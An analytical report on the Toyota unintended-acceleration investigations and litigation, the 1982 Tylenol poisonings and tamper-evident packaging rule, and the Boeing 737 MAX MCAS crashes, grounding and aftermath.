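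The throttle is a valve that controls how much air enters the engine, and so how much power the engine produces. In older Camrys the pedal pulled it open with a cable. From the 2002 model year, sensors in the pedal sent voltages to a computer, which calculated how far to open the throttle and drove a small motor to move it. Engineers call this electronic throttle control.

### Floor mats and sticking pedals

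NHTSA looked into Toyota's throttles several times before 2009. In 2004 it investigated the Camry's new electronic system, found no failed parts or stored error codes, and closed the case. NHTSA's *Technical Assessment of Toyota Electronic Throttle Control (ETC) Systems* (2011) describes a different kind of complaint that arrived in 2007. Drivers of the new Lexus ES 350, a Toyota luxury model, reported that after they deliberately pressed the accelerator hard, the car kept accelerating when they lifted their foot. Investigators found that a loose rubber all-weather mat on top of the carpet mat could trap the pedal. Toyota recalled 55,000 mats that September but did not change the pedals.

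On 28 August 2009 Mark Saylor, an off-duty highway patrol officer, was driving a Lexus ES 350 that a dealer near San Diego had lent him. The car accelerated and would not slow down. A passenger phoned the emergency services shortly before the crash, which killed all four people in the car. Broadcasters across the country later played the recording of the call. The dealer had fitted a floor mat made for a Lexus SUV, and the fire after the crash melted it onto the accelerator. Three days before the crash, another customer had reported the same problem with the same car after pulling the pedal free.

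Saylor's brakes showed severe heat damage, so he had evidently tried to stop. Power brakes rely on vacuum from the engine, which produces little at full throttle. Stored vacuum gives the first press of the brake full assistance, but a driver who pumps the pedal soon uses it up. The car also had a start button instead of a key, and the driver had to hold the button down to switch off the engine while moving. When NHTSA surveyed ES 350 owners in 2007, many did not know this.

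In October 2009 Toyota recalled 3.8 million vehicles to reshape their pedals, and it gave those with start buttons new software that let the brake override the accelerator. In January 2010 it recalled 2.3 million vehicles whose pedals could stick or return slowly, and added 1.1 million to the earlier floor-mat recall. Ray LaHood, the Secretary of Transportation, told owners of recalled Toyotas to stop driving them, then retracted the advice. According to a February 2011 press release from the U.S. Department of Transportation, Toyota paid $48.8 million in civil penalties because several recalls were late. One fine of $16.4 million, the legal maximum, was for taking more than four months to report the sticking pedals, when the law allowed five working days.

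### Congress turns to the electronics

Congressional committees held seven hearings in the four months after the January recalls. David Gilbert, a professor at Southern Illinois University, testified that he had made Toyotas accelerate by introducing electrical faults into their pedal circuits. His experiment showed that the safeguards could miss a fault, but not that the fault had ever arisen in a car nobody had rewired. Other witnesses doubted that NHTSA had the expertise to find an electronic defect. At Congress's request, the Department of Transportation commissioned a study of Toyota's electronics from NASA and a broader study from the National Academies.

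Publicity even increased the number of reported deaths. By the end of 2010, NHTSA had received 75 complaints about fatal incidents, covering 93 deaths, and 64 of the 75 arrived after the October 2009 recall. In 22 of them, the car had no electronic throttle. The agency confirmed a vehicle fault in only one of the reported incidents, the San Diego crash. It also confirmed a fault in a 2007 San Jose crash for which nobody had filed a complaint.

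Safety Research & Strategies (2011), a consultancy that had worked for lawyers suing Toyota, argued that publicity could not explain all the complaints, because Camrys with electronic throttles had drawn complaints at a higher rate than those without even before the first news reports. NASA's *National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Toyota Unintended Acceleration Investigation* (2011) found no consistent pattern across Toyota's models. When the electronic throttle was introduced, complaints rose slightly for some models and stayed level or fell for others.

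Even a clear rise would not have proved the electronics were at fault, because the pedals changed at the same time. NHTSA measured the 2002 Camry and found that its accelerator sat closer to the brake than before and took a similar effort to press. Drivers might have confused the two pedals more often, but the agency had no evidence that they did.

### What NASA examined and found

NASA's engineers concentrated on the 2005 Camry. With access to Toyota's designs and engineers, they used automated tools and computer models to examine more than 280,000 lines of software. NHTSA also gave them access to six cars obtained from owners who had complained, and they exposed these to electromagnetic interference well above the levels that certification requires. Some engines slowed or stalled, but none accelerated. The team also studied NHTSA's complaint records. Of 426,911 complaints, 9,698 reported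 unintended acceleration, and 3,054 of those involved Toyotas.

In one complainant's pedal, a tin whisker, a hair-thin crystal that can grow from tin plating, had connected the outputs of two sensors meant to check each other. In NASA's tests, a car with this fault could jerk forward when the driver pressed the pedal slowly, sometimes without any warning light, but it slowed as soon as the driver released the pedal. To race by itself, the car would have needed a second fault with exactly the right electrical resistance at the right moment, and there was no sign of such double faults in the warranty records.

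An undetected software failure, the other theoretical cause of a wide-open throttle that NASA identified, was harder to rule out. Toyota reported 35 million miles of testing on the complete system between 2005 and 2010, while owners reported unintended acceleration about once in 1.4 billion miles. Even if software had caused every reported case, the tests would have had only about a 2.5 percent chance of encountering one (35 million ÷ 1.4 billion). Many incidents go unreported, so the true chance may have been higher, but the absence of a failure in Toyota's tests is still weak evidence against so rare a fault.

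NASA's software appendix also lists unfinished work. The team did not start building a version of the complete code that it could run on its own computers until mid-July 2010, and had reached only intermediate results. It had also left some recursion unanalysed. Recursion, in which part of a program calls itself directly or through other parts, makes the program's memory use hard to predict.

NASA concluded that the electronics were unlikely to have caused the large throttle openings owners described, but added that the absence of proof against the system "does not vindicate" it.

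### From "unlikely" to "no electronic-based cause"

LaHood announced the results in February 2011 in much stronger terms: "There is no electronic-based cause for unintended high-speed acceleration in Toyotas." IEEE Spectrum reported the next day that he had repeated the claim to the *Washington Post* and added "Period." Michael Kirsch, who led NASA's team, told the newspaper that an electronic cause was unlikely but that he could not call it impossible. Toyota said its system was designed so that such acceleration "cannot occur", and its shares rose about 5 percent.

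Finding no evidence of a cause makes that cause unlikely only if it would probably have left evidence. NASA could use the warranty records to argue that faulty pedal sensors would probably have left evidence, but it had no equivalent argument for the software. LaHood's statement therefore went furthest beyond the evidence on the software.

He had a practical reason to speak plainly, since millions of owners wanted to know whether their cars were safe. But "no known electronic cause" would have been just as plain, and would have remained true whatever the lawyers suing Toyota found later. One of those lawyers immediately said that the report did not end the matter, because owners of repaired cars were still complaining.

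### The wrong pedal

Most complaints differed from the San Diego crash. Typically, the car surged forward while the driver was parking or moving slowly, and the driver reported that the brakes had failed at the same moment. NHTSA had seen this pattern in the 1980s with the Audi 5000, which drew 556 complaints of unintended acceleration per 100,000 cars, compared with an average of 28 for all makes. In November 1986, *60 Minutes* broadcast a report on the Audi called "Out of Control".

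According to the Transportation Research Board, the National Academies division that carried out the broader study, government engineers investigating the Audi could find no combination of faults that would open the throttle and disable the brakes at the same time without leaving a trace. They concluded that drivers were pressing the accelerator instead of the brake, and asked why Audi owners did this so often. The pedals and seat were arranged differently from those of American cars, and many of the drivers had not owned the car for long. A fault in the device that regulated idle speed could also make the engine surge, which might have startled drivers into pressing the wrong pedal.

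A second government study, *An Examination of Sudden Acceleration* (1989), reached similar conclusions about other makes. Investigators call it the Silver Book, and NHTSA still used its description of pedal error to sort complaints during the Toyota crisis. In the 1990s more carmakers fitted a lock that keeps the car in park until the driver presses the brake, and reports of surges in car parks and driveways fell substantially. A car's design can therefore matter even when the driver pressed the wrong pedal.

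In 2010 NHTSA had readings from event data recorders, which the Audi investigators had lacked. It inspected 58 crashed Toyotas whose drivers had reported, or were thought to have experienced, unintended acceleration. It set aside six because it had no usable data and 12 because they turned out not to involve unintended acceleration. Of the remaining 40 crashes, a floor mat had caused one, and the agency attributed the other 39 to pedal error. In 29 of those 39, the recorder showed no braking, and in six the driver braked only in the last second or so. Twenty-four of the 39 drivers were 65 or older.

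This is strong evidence that pedal error was common, but it has two gaps. First, the recorders also showed steady or increasing pressure on the accelerator in 35 of the 39 crashes, but they took that reading from the pedal's own sensors, so they could not distinguish a pressed pedal from a fault that produced the same signal. The brake-light switch readings are more convincing because they do not depend on those sensors. Second, the 2005 Camry's recorder stored no pre-crash data, so the inspections could not directly test the model that NASA had studied most closely.

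### The National Academies' review

The National Academies' committee reported in January 2012 that NHTSA had been justified in closing its investigation of the electronics and had sound reasons for suspecting pedal error. But the committee thought the agency should also examine what about a car might lead its driver to press the wrong pedal.

The Transportation Research Board was more critical of NHTSA's technical competence, calling it "troubling" that the agency could not convincingly answer questions about the electronics without NASA's help. Electronic throttles were simple and mature compared with the systems carmakers were developing, and the Board's committee expected later systems to come under suspicion more often.

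NHTSA sets performance standards and looks for defects once cars are on the road, whereas the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) closely oversees how aircraft manufacturers check their designs. The committee did not recommend copying the FAA, which would have required far more money and a different kind of agency. It proposed a permanent panel of outside experts and a review of the skills that defect investigators would need. It declined to say how many electronics engineers NHTSA should hire, because the agency had no long-term plan explaining what they would do.

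NHTSA replied that it had already taken steps to strengthen its electronics expertise and would consider the recommendations carefully, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *More Auto Oversight Needed After Toyota Sudden Acceleration Problems, Panel Says* (2012).

### Bookout v. Toyota

In September 2007 Jean Bookout, aged 76, was leaving a highway in Oklahoma in a 2005 Camry and could not stop. The car crashed, seriously injuring her and killing her passenger, Barbara Schwarz. Bookout and Schwarz's family sued, and the case went to trial in October 2013. Toyota's lawyers argued that Bookout had pressed the wrong pedal.

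The plaintiffs' main software witness was Michael Barr, an engineer who specialises in embedded systems, the computers built into machines. He and his team had studied Toyota's code over about 18 months, in a secure room in Maryland. The slides for his testimony, Barr, in *2005 Camry L4 Software Analysis*, set out how the software could cause a car to accelerate:

1. The engine computer runs 24 small programs, called tasks, and all of them should run continuously. The operating system keeps a record in memory of which tasks are active.
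2. A software bug or an electrical disturbance corrupts the memory. Changing a single bit in that record can stop a task, which engineers call task death.
3. The task that stops is the one that converts the position of the pedal into a throttle command. Barr called it "Task X".
4. A separate task, which drives the throttle motor, is still running. It keeps applying the last command, so the throttle stays open whatever the driver does with the accelerator.
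5. Most of the safeguards fail as well, because Task X also runs the failsafe modes and records most of the error codes.
6. When the driver restarts the engine, the software works normally again and no evidence remains.

Two other safeguards should have caught the failure. The computer had a watchdog timer, a device that restarts a program when it stops responding, but Toyota's version could not detect the death of most tasks. A separate monitoring chip reacted only to a change in the brake pedal. If the driver was already braking when Task X died, the chip did nothing until the driver took their foot completely off the brake, which few people would do in a runaway car.

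Engineers working for the plaintiffs tested this by stopping the task in real Camrys. In one test, with the cruise control set to 68 miles per hour, the car went past 90, and no failsafe activated for 30 seconds.

Barr also argued that NASA had relied on incorrect information. NASA believed that the main computer's memory could detect and correct errors, but according to Barr it had no such protection. Toyota had told NASA that the stack, an area of memory that programs use for temporary data, was never more than 41 percent full. That figure came from an automated tool that could not account for recursion. Barr calculated 94 percent before counting recursion. If the stack overflowed, it could overwrite the operating system's record of active tasks. NASA had never received the monitoring chip's code, which Toyota itself did not have.

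The jury found Toyota liable and awarded $3 million in compensation. It also found that the company had acted with reckless disregard for others' rights, which made punitive damages possible, but Toyota settled for an undisclosed sum before the jury could set them. Two weeks earlier, a Los Angeles jury had found Toyota not liable for another fatal Camry crash. The plaintiffs in that case had focused on the lack of a brake override.

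### Whether the fault caused the crash

The tests supported Barr's claim that the death of Task X could leave the throttle open, but they could not show that Task X had died in Bookout's car six years earlier. Barr told the court that he could not identify the specific defect with certainty, but that he considered the death of Task X more likely than not. He reached this conclusion largely by elimination: there was no sign of a trapped pedal or a mechanical fault, there was testimony that an alert driver had used the brakes, and the car had taken longer to stop than it should have with the throttle closed.

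David Cummings challenged this reasoning in a 2016 article in *IEEE Technology and Society Magazine*, *Embedded Software Under the Courtroom Microscope*. He argued that the testimony had identified possible faults without showing that any of them had caused the crash. Neither man was a disinterested observer, since Cummings disclosed that he had done work for the industry and Barr had testified for the plaintiffs.

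Barr's own figures partly support Cummings. At 94 percent full, the stack has not overflowed and has about 250 bytes left. Recursion might use those up, but the slides record no overflow in a car on the road. The lack of physical evidence does not count against Barr's theory, however, because under that theory a restart would erase the evidence.

Unexplained engine stalls offer another test of the theory. When the plaintiffs' engineers stopped other tasks, they found that stopping any one of five could stall the engine. If memory corruption affected tasks at random, there should have been several unexplained stalls for every runaway car. This argument resembles NASA's argument from warranty repairs and has a similar weakness, because an overflowing stack would damage whatever lay next to it in memory rather than tasks at random.

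Barr's theory also cannot explain most of the complaints. About three-quarters of those about 2002–2006 Camrys were of high-power acceleration from a standstill or low speed. Task death leaves the brakes working, and NHTSA found in tests that a Camry's brakes could overcome even a wide-open throttle when a surge began at low speed, so a driver who braked firmly should have stopped. The theory fits better when a car is already moving fast and the driver pumps the brakes, as Barr believed had happened to Bookout.

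NHTSA and the Oklahoma jury could both have been right. NHTSA can order a recall only if it shows that a defect has caused, or is likely to cause, a substantial number of failures. A civil jury only has to decide what probably happened in one car, so a very rare software fault might meet the jury's standard but not the agency's. There is strong evidence that Toyota's safeguards had serious gaps, but only weak evidence that software caused many of the reported incidents. Nobody has established whether a software fault caused Bookout's crash.

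### What the $1.2 billion penalty was for

In March 2014 federal prosecutors in New York charged Toyota with wire fraud for misleading American consumers about floor mats and sticking pedals. Under a deferred prosecution agreement, the company admitted its conduct, paid a $1.2 billion penalty and accepted an independent monitor for three years. Prosecutors dropped the charge in 2017. The penalty had nothing to do with software, although people often cite it as proof that Toyota's software was defective.

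After the San Diego crash, Toyota assured the public that its floor-mat recall addressed the root cause, although it knew the recall left out other models whose pedals a mat could also trap. It also hid the sticking pedals from NHTSA. Its staff planned to change the pedal's design in autumn 2009 but cancelled the change to keep the agency from discovering the defect.

Toyota's December 2012 settlement with owners who said the crisis had reduced the value of their cars adds to the confusion. The settlement was worth more than $1 billion, and Toyota did not admit to any defect in the electronics.

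The concealment gave people a good reason to doubt Toyota's denials, although it does not make an electronic fault more likely. The company had been publicly wrong about the mats, and it had supplied much of the information NASA relied on.

### What became of the proposed rules

In February 2011, NHTSA said it would propose three rules by the end of the year. It proposed only one on time, and notices in the *Federal Register* show that none of the three became binding in the form proposed.

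| Proposed requirement | Date of proposal | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A standard way to switch off cars with start buttons | December 2011 | No final rule had followed by 2021, when Congress ordered one on a different danger: engines that owners leave running by mistake |
| Brake override in all light vehicles | April 2012 | NHTSA never issued a final rule; carmakers widely fitted the software voluntarily |
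| Event data recorders in all light vehicles | December 2012 | NHTSA withdrew the proposal in February 2019 because 99.6 percent of new light vehicles already had them |

The crisis may have encouraged carmakers to adopt brake override, which Toyota added to its own cars during the recalls. The crisis probably had little effect on the spread of data recorders, since NHTSA estimated in 2012 that about 96 percent of 2013 models would have them even without a rule requiring them.

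Congress did not pass the Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 2010, although the hearings had seemed likely to produce it. The bill would have required rules on brake override, start buttons and data recorders, but it never reached a vote in the full House or Senate. It expired when that Congress ended in January 2011, a month before NASA's results came out, so LaHood's announcement cannot have caused its failure. A 2012 transport law adopted some of the bill's less contentious ideas, raising the maximum fine for a related series of violations to $35 million and requiring NHTSA to study whether vehicle electronics needed their own safety standards.

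## Tylenol and the Boeing 737 MAX: crises whose causes were settled

Investigators never settled whether electronics played a part in Toyota's crisis, but they agree on what physically happened in the Tylenol poisonings and the 737 MAX crashes. In 1982 someone put cyanide into capsules of Tylenol, a painkiller, and seven people in the Chicago area died. In 2018 and 2019 Boeing's flight-control software pushed two airliners into dives that killed 346 people. The American government published a rule to prevent drug tampering 37 days after the first Tylenol deaths. It didn't ground the 737 MAX until 135 days after the first crash, three days after the second.

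### From a local warning to a national recall

On the morning of 29 September 1982, Mary Kellerman, 12, took Extra-Strength Tylenol for a cold and died. Adam Janus, 27, died the same day in a nearby suburb. His brother and sister-in-law took capsules from a bottle they found at his home, where the family had gathered, and died too. HeinOnline's *Poison on the Shelves* names three other women, the last of whom the police found dead on 1 October.

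Pharmacy Times' *Changes in the Law Result From OTC Drug Product Tampering* (2022) gives the usual account of what followed, in which the manufacturer "immediately" recalled more than 31 million bottles. Official documents show a slower sequence. The Alaska State Legislature (1983) kept two of them on file while it considered a tampering law of its own. One is the testimony that Arthur Hull Hayes, head of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), gave Congress on 15 October 1982. The other is the federal packaging rule as the *Federal Register* printed it. Together they give these dates:

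- **30 September:** A county medical examiner reported the deaths. McNeil, the Johnson & Johnson subsidiary that made Tylenol, withdrew one production lot nationwide, and the FDA told consumers to avoid Extra-Strength capsules.
- **1 October:** McNeil withdrew a second lot. Shops in greater Chicago took all Extra-Strength capsules off sale.
- **4 October:** The FDA learned late in the evening that a man in Oroville, California, had fallen ill after taking Tylenol. His capsules contained strychnine, and he recovered.
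- **5 October:** McNeil asked retailers across the country to withdraw all Extra-Strength and Regular Strength capsules.

Johnson & Johnson's chairman, James Burke, had wanted to recall all Extra-Strength capsules a day earlier. Moore (1982) reported in *The fight to save Tylenol*, a November *Fortune* article, that both the FBI and the FDA advised against it. The FBI feared that a recall would show the poisoner he was winning, and the FDA thought it might cause more anxiety than it relieved. The FDA changed its mind after the Oroville case. This is Burke's own account, but it fits the official dates.

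The delay caused no deaths, though neither the company nor the FDA could have known on 4 October that it would cause none. The FDA tested 1.7 million capsules and found no cyanide outside the Chicago area, where shops had already cleared their shelves.

### How investigators ruled out the factories

The poisoned capsules came from two factories, in Pennsylvania and Texas, which had made them in three different months. Johnson & Johnson learned of the Texas lot early on 1 October, about a day after the first press call. It was very unlikely that someone had poisoned capsules at both plants and that they had all then reached one city in the same week.

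Other evidence supported the same conclusion. One victim's bottle held both Regular Strength and Extra-Strength capsules, which McNeil made on separate lines, and only the Extra-Strength capsules contained cyanide. Cyanide begins to damage a gelatin capsule after six or seven days, and the capsules the FDA recovered were only starting to deteriorate, so someone must have filled them recently, probably after they reached the shops.

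The FDA admitted it had no conclusive evidence of exactly how the tampering had happened. A court convicted James Lewis of trying to extort money from Johnson & Johnson, but nobody has stood trial for the murders. These gaps mattered little to regulators, because tamper-evident packaging is a sensible precaution whoever the poisoner was.

### Why a federal rule took five weeks

The FDA's rule, published on 5 November 1982, required most over-the-counter medicines to have a package with "an indicator or barrier to entry" that would make tampering visible. The agency listed eleven suitable designs, such as film wrappers and seals under the cap, and let manufacturers choose among them or invent others. Capsules and liquids had to comply by 7 February 1983, and tablets by 5 May. Old stock could stay on the shelves until 6 February 1984.

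Tamper-resistant packaging was cheap and already on the market. The FDA estimated that it would cost one or two cents a package, or $20 million to $40 million a year for about two billion packages. Perhaps 10 to 30 percent of the products already had suitable packaging. The agency had previously required seals on eye medicines because people had been opening them in shops, using them and putting them back.

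Manufacturers also wanted a federal rule. Cook County, which includes Chicago, passed its own packaging ordinance on 4 October, and other places were considering theirs. A company that sold the same bottle in every state could have faced dozens of conflicting requirements. The Proprietary Association, the industry's trade body, set up a technical committee that met on 7 October and had a proposed standard ready a week later. The FDA based its rule largely on that standard and declared that the federal rule overrode state and local ones.

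Tylenol's packaging had met every existing requirement, so manufacturers could support a stricter one without admitting fault. The FDA did not need a new law because it already had authority over manufacturing practices. It argued that each publicised poisoning made copycat attacks more likely, so it skipped the usual consultation and took comments after issuing the rule.

The rule may have changed less than its speed suggests. The FDA expected that many of the remaining products, probably most, would have moved to safer packaging without it. Retail Brew's *Total recall* notes that Johnson & Johnson unveiled a triple-sealed Tylenol package on 11 November, six days after the rule came out, so the company had probably begun work on it before then. The rule added a deadline, a single standard and a label identifying the seal buyers should check.

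Congress took much longer, although hardly anyone opposed punishing product tampering. President Reagan wrote in *Statement on Signing the Federal Anti-Tampering Act* (1983) that federal jurisdiction over such crimes had been doubtful and that federal law had treated tampering only as a misdemeanour. The Senate passed a bill in 1982, but Congress attached it to a House bill that Reagan considered defective, and he refused to sign the package in January 1983. The Senate passed a new version on 9 May and the House an amended one on 29 September (U.S. Congress, *Federal Anti-Tampering Act*, 1983). Reagan approved it on 13 October. The maximum penalty for tampering that causes a death became life imprisonment and a fine of $100,000.

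### The fall and recovery of Tylenol's market share

Published figures for Tylenol's share of the painkiller market before the poisonings differ slightly. EBSCO gives 34 percent, Moore and *Time*'s *A Hard Decision to Swallow* give 35, and Retail Brew gives 37. None of them explains which products or months it counted, and differences in what was counted could easily account for the three-point gap. *Time* and Retail Brew agree that the share fell to 7 percent. That is a loss of 80 percent from *Time*'s starting figure and 81 percent from Retail Brew's, so the choice of starting figure hardly matters. Moore also reports that sales at first dropped by 80 percent.

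The Los Angeles Times' *Tylenol Maker Faces Difficult Task to Rescue Product* gives a much smaller figure, reporting that retailers' orders for capsules fell by 25 percent in the first two weeks. This figure does not measure Tylenol's market share.

Part of the collapse happened because capsules, which made up 35 to 40 percent of the Tylenol line, were no longer on the shelves. If every capsule buyer had switched to another brand and nobody else had, Tylenol's market share would have fallen from 35 percent to between 21 and 23 percent. The rest of the fall, at least 14 percentage points, came from people who avoided Tylenol products that had not been poisoned.

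Johnson & Johnson's surveys showed the same reaction. Although 87 percent of the Tylenol users surveyed said they realised the maker was not responsible for the deaths, 61 percent said they were unlikely to buy Extra-Strength capsules again, and 50 percent said the same of the tablets. McNeil's president, Joseph Chiesa, warned that such surveys measured attitudes, not behaviour, and later sales proved him right.

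Tylenol's market share had recovered to 24 percent by December 1982, according to the public relations firm Communiqué PR, and to 30 percent after a year, according to Retail Brew. The 30 percent figure was between 81 and 86 percent of its former share, depending on which estimate of the former share is used. The advertising executive Jerry Della Femina had predicted that the Tylenol name would disappear within a year.

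### Whether candour saved the brand

Business schools teach this recovery as a lesson in honesty. Johnson & Johnson did open its doors to reporters and correct its mistakes quickly. On the first day, McNeil's managers mistakenly said there was no cyanide on the premises. The next morning, the company told the press that a laboratory beside the factory used it to test raw materials.

But Johnson & Johnson could easily be honest because it had not caused the poisonings. Toyota and Boeing both had something damaging to hide, and we cannot tell from the Tylenol case whether full disclosure would have protected them. Alan Hilburg, who advised Johnson & Johnson at the time, later said that the company had expected people to judge its response, not the cause of the problem. The survey suggests that the cause mattered a good deal, since so many customers knew that the company was not to blame.

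The company also spent heavily. It put the cost of the recall at $100 million before tax, and *Time* estimated the total, including promotion of the new packages, at $300 million. It gave away millions of coupons and sent 2,259 salespeople to persuade doctors and pharmacists to recommend the tablets. Burke said the decisions would have been much harder for a separate company without Johnson & Johnson's resources. The company could also draw on customers' long experience with Tylenol, which many had first taken in hospital or on a doctor's advice. Frequent users were much more willing than occasional ones to return to the brand.

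The triple seal probably helped too, because it addressed the danger people feared. Nobody can tell how much of the recovery came from candour, because all of these changes happened at once. Candour may have been necessary, since a cover-up would have given customers a reason to blame the company, but it was certainly not the only cause.

### The death in 1986 and the end of Tylenol capsules

In February 1986 a woman in Westchester County, New York, died after taking a Tylenol capsule that contained cyanide. Capsules then accounted for about a third of the brand's $525 million in annual sales. Burke was still chairman, and the company responded as openly as before, but many capsule users it surveyed did not know whether they would ever buy the product again.

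This time Johnson & Johnson gave up the capsules and replaced them with caplets, solid capsule-shaped tablets it had introduced in 1984. President Reagan praised Burke in front of other business leaders, but the victim's mother said the decision came "three years too late". The Los Angeles Times' *Tylenol Scare Cited as J&J Reports Loss* reported that the company lost $136.5 million in the first quarter of 1986, although that figure also included the sale of a subsidiary and other write-offs.

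The FDA's *Tamper-Evident Packaging Requirements for Over-The-Counter Human Drug Products* (1994) counts three deaths from poisoned capsules in 1986. Two of the victims had taken capsules of Excedrin, another painkiller, that Stella Nickell had filled with cyanide to kill her husband and collect more insurance money. She became the first person convicted under the Anti-Tampering Act.

Every known death from contaminated non-prescription medicine had involved two-piece hard capsules, which are easy to pull apart and refill. The 1982 rule had left them on sale and relied on buyers to notice a broken seal. In 1991 two people in Washington State died from fake Sudafed capsules, even though the capsules were the wrong size and the foil was visibly cut. The FDA later replaced the term "tamper-resistant" with "tamper-evident", partly to remind people that they had to check for tampering.

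### One sensor and an unfamiliar system

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and Boeing mounted them higher and further forward. When the aircraft flew with its nose at a steep angle, the engine housings produced extra lift, which made the nose rise too easily. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) so that the aircraft would handle like its predecessors. It worked in four steps:

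1. A vane on the side of the nose measured the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air.
2. If that angle was too high while the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps up, MCAS tilted the stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down.
3. The pilots could reverse this movement with a switch on the control column.
4. Five seconds after they released the switch, MCAS could push the nose down again if the reading was still too high.

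The aircraft had two of these vanes, but MCAS used only one at a time, so a single faulty vane could start the cycle and keep it going. An early version of MCAS had been less dangerous because it also needed a signal from a sensor that measured acceleration. In 2016 Boeing extended the system to lower speeds, removed that condition and let MCAS move the stabiliser about four times as far. Boeing assumed in its safety analysis that pilots would recognise the problem and respond within a few seconds.

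Few pilots knew the system existed, because Boeing had left it out of their manual. Airlines buy a new version of a familiar aircraft partly to avoid expensive retraining. One pilot said his preparation for the MAX was an hour's lesson on an iPad, according to Quartz's *Boeing’s cold-blooded risk calculation may tarnish trust in “self-driving” cars for years*.

Before the first crash, mechanics at the Indonesian airline Lion Air fitted a vane that read 21 degrees too high. On the next flight, MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. With help from an off-duty pilot riding in the cockpit, the crew switched off the motor that moved the stabiliser and landed safely. The following morning, 29 October 2018, the same aircraft took off as Flight 610 with a different crew. The captain countered MCAS more than 20 times before he handed over the controls. The aircraft then dived into the Java Sea, killing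 all 189 people on board.

### The five months between the crashes

Much of the early discussion was about the pilots. On 7 November the American aviation regulator, the FAA, issued an emergency directive that told crews to use an existing procedure for a stabiliser that moves by itself. The directive did not name MCAS. Boeing described the system to airlines three days later, and many pilots were angry that they had not heard of it before.

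When Indonesian investigators published a preliminary report that month, Boeing stressed in a public statement that the previous crew had used the procedure successfully. This was true, and it showed that a crew could cope with the failure, but it also suggested that coping might take a third pilot with his hands free.

In December 2018, the FAA estimated that the MAX would have about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's 45-year life, or roughly one every three years, if Boeing did not fix the software. A House committee released the analysis a year later. At that rate, the chance of a crash in any five months would be about 13 percent. The chance that winter should have been far lower, because airlines had fewer than 400 of the 4,800 aircraft that the FAA expected them to operate eventually. The agency let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on new software.

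For this estimate, the agency assumed that 99 crews out of 100 would respond correctly, although whether pilots could be relied on was in dispute. A second crash within five months was strong evidence that the estimate was much too low.

Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board. One of its vanes had failed just after take-off. The crew switched off the stabiliser motor, as the FAA's directive advised, but the aircraft was flying so fast that they apparently could not turn the stabiliser by hand. They switched the motor on again, and MCAS pushed the nose down once more. The pilots had left the engines at take-off power, which made the problem worse, and American investigators later complained that the Ethiopian report paid too little attention to this. Even so, the directive had relied on crews being able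 to turn the stabiliser by hand.

The delay saved Boeing very little. Grounding the MAX in November 2018 would have been expensive, but Boeing and the airlines had to pay for a grounding anyway. Waiting gained them about five months of flights and deliveries, and in that time a second crash killed 157 people. This is easier to see in hindsight, because Boeing expected to have new software ready within months. But it already knew that one bad sensor could set off MCAS, and the pilots were the only protection until the software was ready.

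Boeing's legal costs were still growing in 2026. In August a Chicago jury awarded $29 million to the family of Mick Ryan, a United Nations employee who died on Flight 302 (CP24, *U.S. jury awards US$29M damages to Boeing 737 Max victim's family*, 2026). At the trial, his widow heard Boeing accept full responsibility for the crash in open court for the first time, according to Finn's *Widow of UN worker killed in 2019 Boeing 737 Max crash* (2026).

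### Twenty months on the ground

China grounded the aircraft on 11 March 2019, and the European Union followed the next day. Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, appealed directly to President Trump to keep it flying. Trump announced an American grounding on 13 March, but told reporters, "We maybe didn't have to make it at all." He wanted to reassure the public and thought the step was important "psychologically". The acting head of the FAA instead cited new satellite data on the flight's path, which had become available that morning. The data showed that the two aircraft had climbed and dived in similar ways, which was evidence that the same failure might have happened twice.

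The FAA lifted the grounding order on 18 November 2020, after 20 months. European regulators followed in January 2021, and Chinese airlines did not resume passenger flights with the MAX until January 2023. The revised MCAS compares both vanes and stays off if they disagree. It acts only once each time the angle becomes too high, and the pilots can always overcome it by pulling on the control column. The FAA also required training in a simulator, which Boeing had worked hard to avoid.

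Boeing had expected a much quicker repair, but in June 2019 FAA pilots testing the new software in a simulator found a separate weakness in the flight-control computer. Engineers who examine a system closely after an accident often find other faults, so the cause of a crash can be clear long before anyone knows how much needs fixing.

### The certification law of 2020

For decades, the FAA had let manufacturers' employees do some of its certification work. For the 737 MAX, Boeing engineers carried out inspections and tests on the agency's behalf. On 5 October 2018, less than four weeks before the Lion Air crash, President Trump signed a law that gave manufacturers a larger role.

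Congress changed direction after the crashes and passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act as part of a large spending bill, which Trump signed on 27 December 2020. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about any system that can move the flight controls without the pilot's command. The FAA approves the individual employees who do certification work on its behalf, and it can fine a manufacturer whose managers put improper pressure on them. The Act also extended protection to whistleblowers.

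The evidence that the incident caused the law is stronger here than in most cases. Congress had just legislated in the opposite direction, so it was probably not already moving toward a stricter law. House investigators also published detailed evidence on MCAS in September 2020, three months before the vote.

Congress later weakened one provision, which required modern crew alerting systems in any aircraft that the FAA certified after December 2022. Two new versions of the MAX were going to miss that deadline, so Congress exempted them that month, on condition that Boeing add other safety features to the whole MAX fleet. Four years after the first crash, legislators were again weighing the cost to Boeing against a possible gain in safety.

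### The criminal case

In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States over what its employees told the FAA about MCAS, not over the system's design. *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit, 2026) describes the allegation that two employees deliberately misled the agency about changes to the system. The FAA group they dealt with decided how much training pilots would need.

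Boeing admitted responsibility and signed a deferred prosecution agreement that included $500 million for the victims' families. A jury later acquitted Mark Forkner, the only Boeing employee to stand trial. The families had not heard about the agreement in advance. In 2023 the trial judge, Reed O'Connor, found that the Justice Department had violated their legal right to be consulted, but held that he could not change the terms.

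In May 2024 the department declared that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to set up an effective programme to prevent fraud. Boeing then agreed to plead guilty, but O'Connor did not approve the deal (Fortune, 2025). Under a new administration, the department signed a non-prosecution agreement in May 2025, promising to drop the charge without a conviction. Boeing agreed to pay or invest $1.1 billion in fines, compensation and safety measures. O'Connor found some of the families' objections compelling, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), but said that he could not block the dismissal, and he granted it on 6 November 2025.

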